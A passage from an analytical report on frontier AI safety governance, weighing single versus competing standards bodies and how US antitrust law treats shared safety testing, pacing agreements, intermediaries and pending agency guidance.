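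The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides* describes a call for binding rules by 28 countries, led by Finland and Norway. They want mandatory testing before release, common standards for reporting incidents, and an institution to set and verify standards. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries that matter most, joined the call. Government control also worries people who don't trust the government involved. TechCentral notes that Washington had forced the shutdown of a leading model, Fable 5, about a month before Hassabis published his proposal, and that critics thought a body with official backing might make it easier to do so again.

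Others would prefer several standards. One faulty standard can mislead every monitor at once, as the failures of the two programming tests showed. Competing standards also allow for countries' different needs. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warns that India could become a "rule-taker", obliged to accept standards it can't check against its own languages and conditions. China has founded a rival organisation in Shanghai with 28 other countries, and its functions include setting standards.

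This approach is weak because a developer can choose the easiest standard. If three bodies each certify models and a company needs approval from only one, each body has a reason to be lenient. Many such texts already exist. On 4 December 2026, executives from several large AI companies came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of another set of principles, which The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes as industry-backed and not designed to shape regulation. The principles would have developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", a commitment that no test could confirm or refute.

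Competition between standards bodies does the least damage when they write different tests and the most when they define compliance differently. Several bodies could write different tests for hacking ability, and a monitor could learn from conflicting results, provided that every developer had to take the same tests and report the results in the same format. That requires authority over all the developers, so governments are better placed to decide who must report and what happens after a breach. An independent technical body is better placed to write and replace the tests.

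### Why shared information is suspect

Whoever writes the standards, the law has to allow companies to use them together. The main American law on such cooperation is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, chiefly those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and don't consider arguments that the result was beneficial. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

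Exchanging information usually falls under the rule of reason. It is suspect because cartel members use it to catch cheats, as in the economic models above, and because companies that know each other's plans may stop competing hard without agreeing to. If one developer learns that its rival will release nothing before June, it can delay its own model or keep its prices up at no risk.

Courts worry most about competitors sharing information that is recent, detailed, confidential and attached to a named company. A safety monitor wants much the same information. Last year's average score for the whole industry would raise no competition concerns, but it would reveal almost nothing about which companies are keeping their commitments today.

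### Testing together and pausing together

In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, stated that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered information such as malware signatures and methods of defence, but not prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

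Reports of model flaws, misuse and safety incidents look very similar. Mondaq's article places other subjects closer to the limits of competition law: model capabilities, release timing, training spending, technical standards and the pace of innovation. Common protocols involve at least two of these, capabilities and technical standards, so they need more care than sharing a description of an attack. They are still much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

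Suppose six developers agree to run the same test of hacking ability on their models and publish the results, but each decides for itself whether to release its model. Customers get accurate information about the products, and no developer has promised to sell less. If the six also agree not to release any model that scores above 50% without certain safeguards, they have jointly limited what they may sell. Courts often accept safety standards for products, but they would ask whether this one was necessary and whom it excluded. If the six agree not to train a larger model until next year, they have directly restricted output and innovation.

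The Seoul commitments are among the safer arrangements under antitrust law because each signatory sets its own threshold. A common binding threshold would be easier to monitor but somewhat harder to defend legally. Conditional promises to slow down are riskier still, because each company agrees to slow down only if its rivals do. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

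Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, a blog post written largely by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), identifies the case as *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Private plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case is a worry for the defendants.

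Good intentions may not protect developers much under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule barring members from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Developers who say they must pause because the race between them is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Developers who share a test can instead say that it helps customers compare products, a benefit to competition that a court can take into account.

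Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Holland & Knight makes this point about the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. Since 2004 the law has also covered organisations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open and balanced, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A Standards Authority controlled by three companies might well fail that test, so the founders have a legal as well as a political reason to admit Cohere.

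### What an intermediary can pass on

Developers can lower the risk by sending their results to an outside evaluator instead of to each other. The evaluator has to be careful about what it passes on, because an exchange through a third party can still be illegal. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) discusses two recent appeal rulings on software that recommends prices to competing sellers. Both depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' confidential data. The case could go ahead if it did, but not if the software worked on each client's data separately.

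Those rulings concern prices, and nobody knows how courts would apply them to safety. By analogy, an evaluator that examined each developer separately and published whether that developer had met a fixed requirement would be fairly safe legally. One that collected all six developers' training plans and advised each how fast to go would look much more like the pricing software.

The traditional precaution is to publish only averages. In their 1990s statements on health care, the two agencies promised not to challenge surveys of prices and wages that met certain conditions, except in unusual cases. A third party had to run the survey, and data shared among competitors had to be more than three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none counting for more than a quarter of it, and no provider's data could be identifiable. These conditions still show what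 reassured the agencies, although they withdrew the statements in 2023, partly because they thought the precautions no longer guaranteed secrecy.

They would make monitoring almost useless if applied to frontier AI. The Authority has only three founders, too few to meet them, and although the accord's six signatories are enough, results three months old might describe models that their developers had already replaced. A rise in six developers' average score from 50 to 53 could also mean either that one developer gained 18 points or that each gained 3.

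A better compromise is to report whether each named developer met a fixed requirement. A report that "Developer B tested the version it released, and its model is below the threshold" identifies B but gives rivals no information about B's next model, costs or release date. Checking each developer separately is therefore probably easier to reconcile with competition law than comparing them all on one scale, especially if the comparison involves unreleased models. Publishing these reports also helps, because customers and regulators then learn as much as rivals do.

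### Where the lawyers disagree

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials appointed by both parties are sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and suggests how to structure safety talks without an exemption.

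Lawyers who advise companies differ mainly in emphasis. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than one would expect from the argument over an exemption. Holland & Knight sees a significant risk in agreements to slow down and considers government involvement, and possibly new legislation, important. Both could be right, because Miller is writing about safety work in general.

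The sharpest disagreement is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes competition experts without naming them. Most oppose an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One trusts the ordinary rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation. Another objects that using the rule this way invites officials to trade off competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and competition agencies are not equipped to do. A third thinks the companies' incentives make them unsuitable for the task and wants the government to regulate them in advance. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

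Almost everyone in the debate thinks that a carefully designed scheme for common tests and report formats is already lawful, so the disagreement hardly affects those. It matters a great deal for a mutual pause, because if courts may not count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit, developers can't agree to pause among themselves without legal risk, however good the monitoring. They would need a law that permits or requires the pause.

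The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In March 2026 a Justice Department official said that the government wanted to make its advice clearer (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who then ran the competition division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and his department was considering guidance on AI safety.

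No such guidance seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department issued a document about AI on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' internal compliance programmes. The document's emphasis on independent testing may encourage companies to have their systems tested, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may share the results.

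Without waiting for general guidance, developers can describe a planned scheme to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the scheme. A letter could cover a common protocol, the list of results to publish and the rules for an intermediary. It would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but courts may find it persuasive, as Mondaq's article notes of agency guidance generally. The minimum internal standards of the White House accord's signatories are due by 31 January 2027. Unless general guidance arrives very soon, the signatories will have to decide without it how much of the work on those standards to do together.
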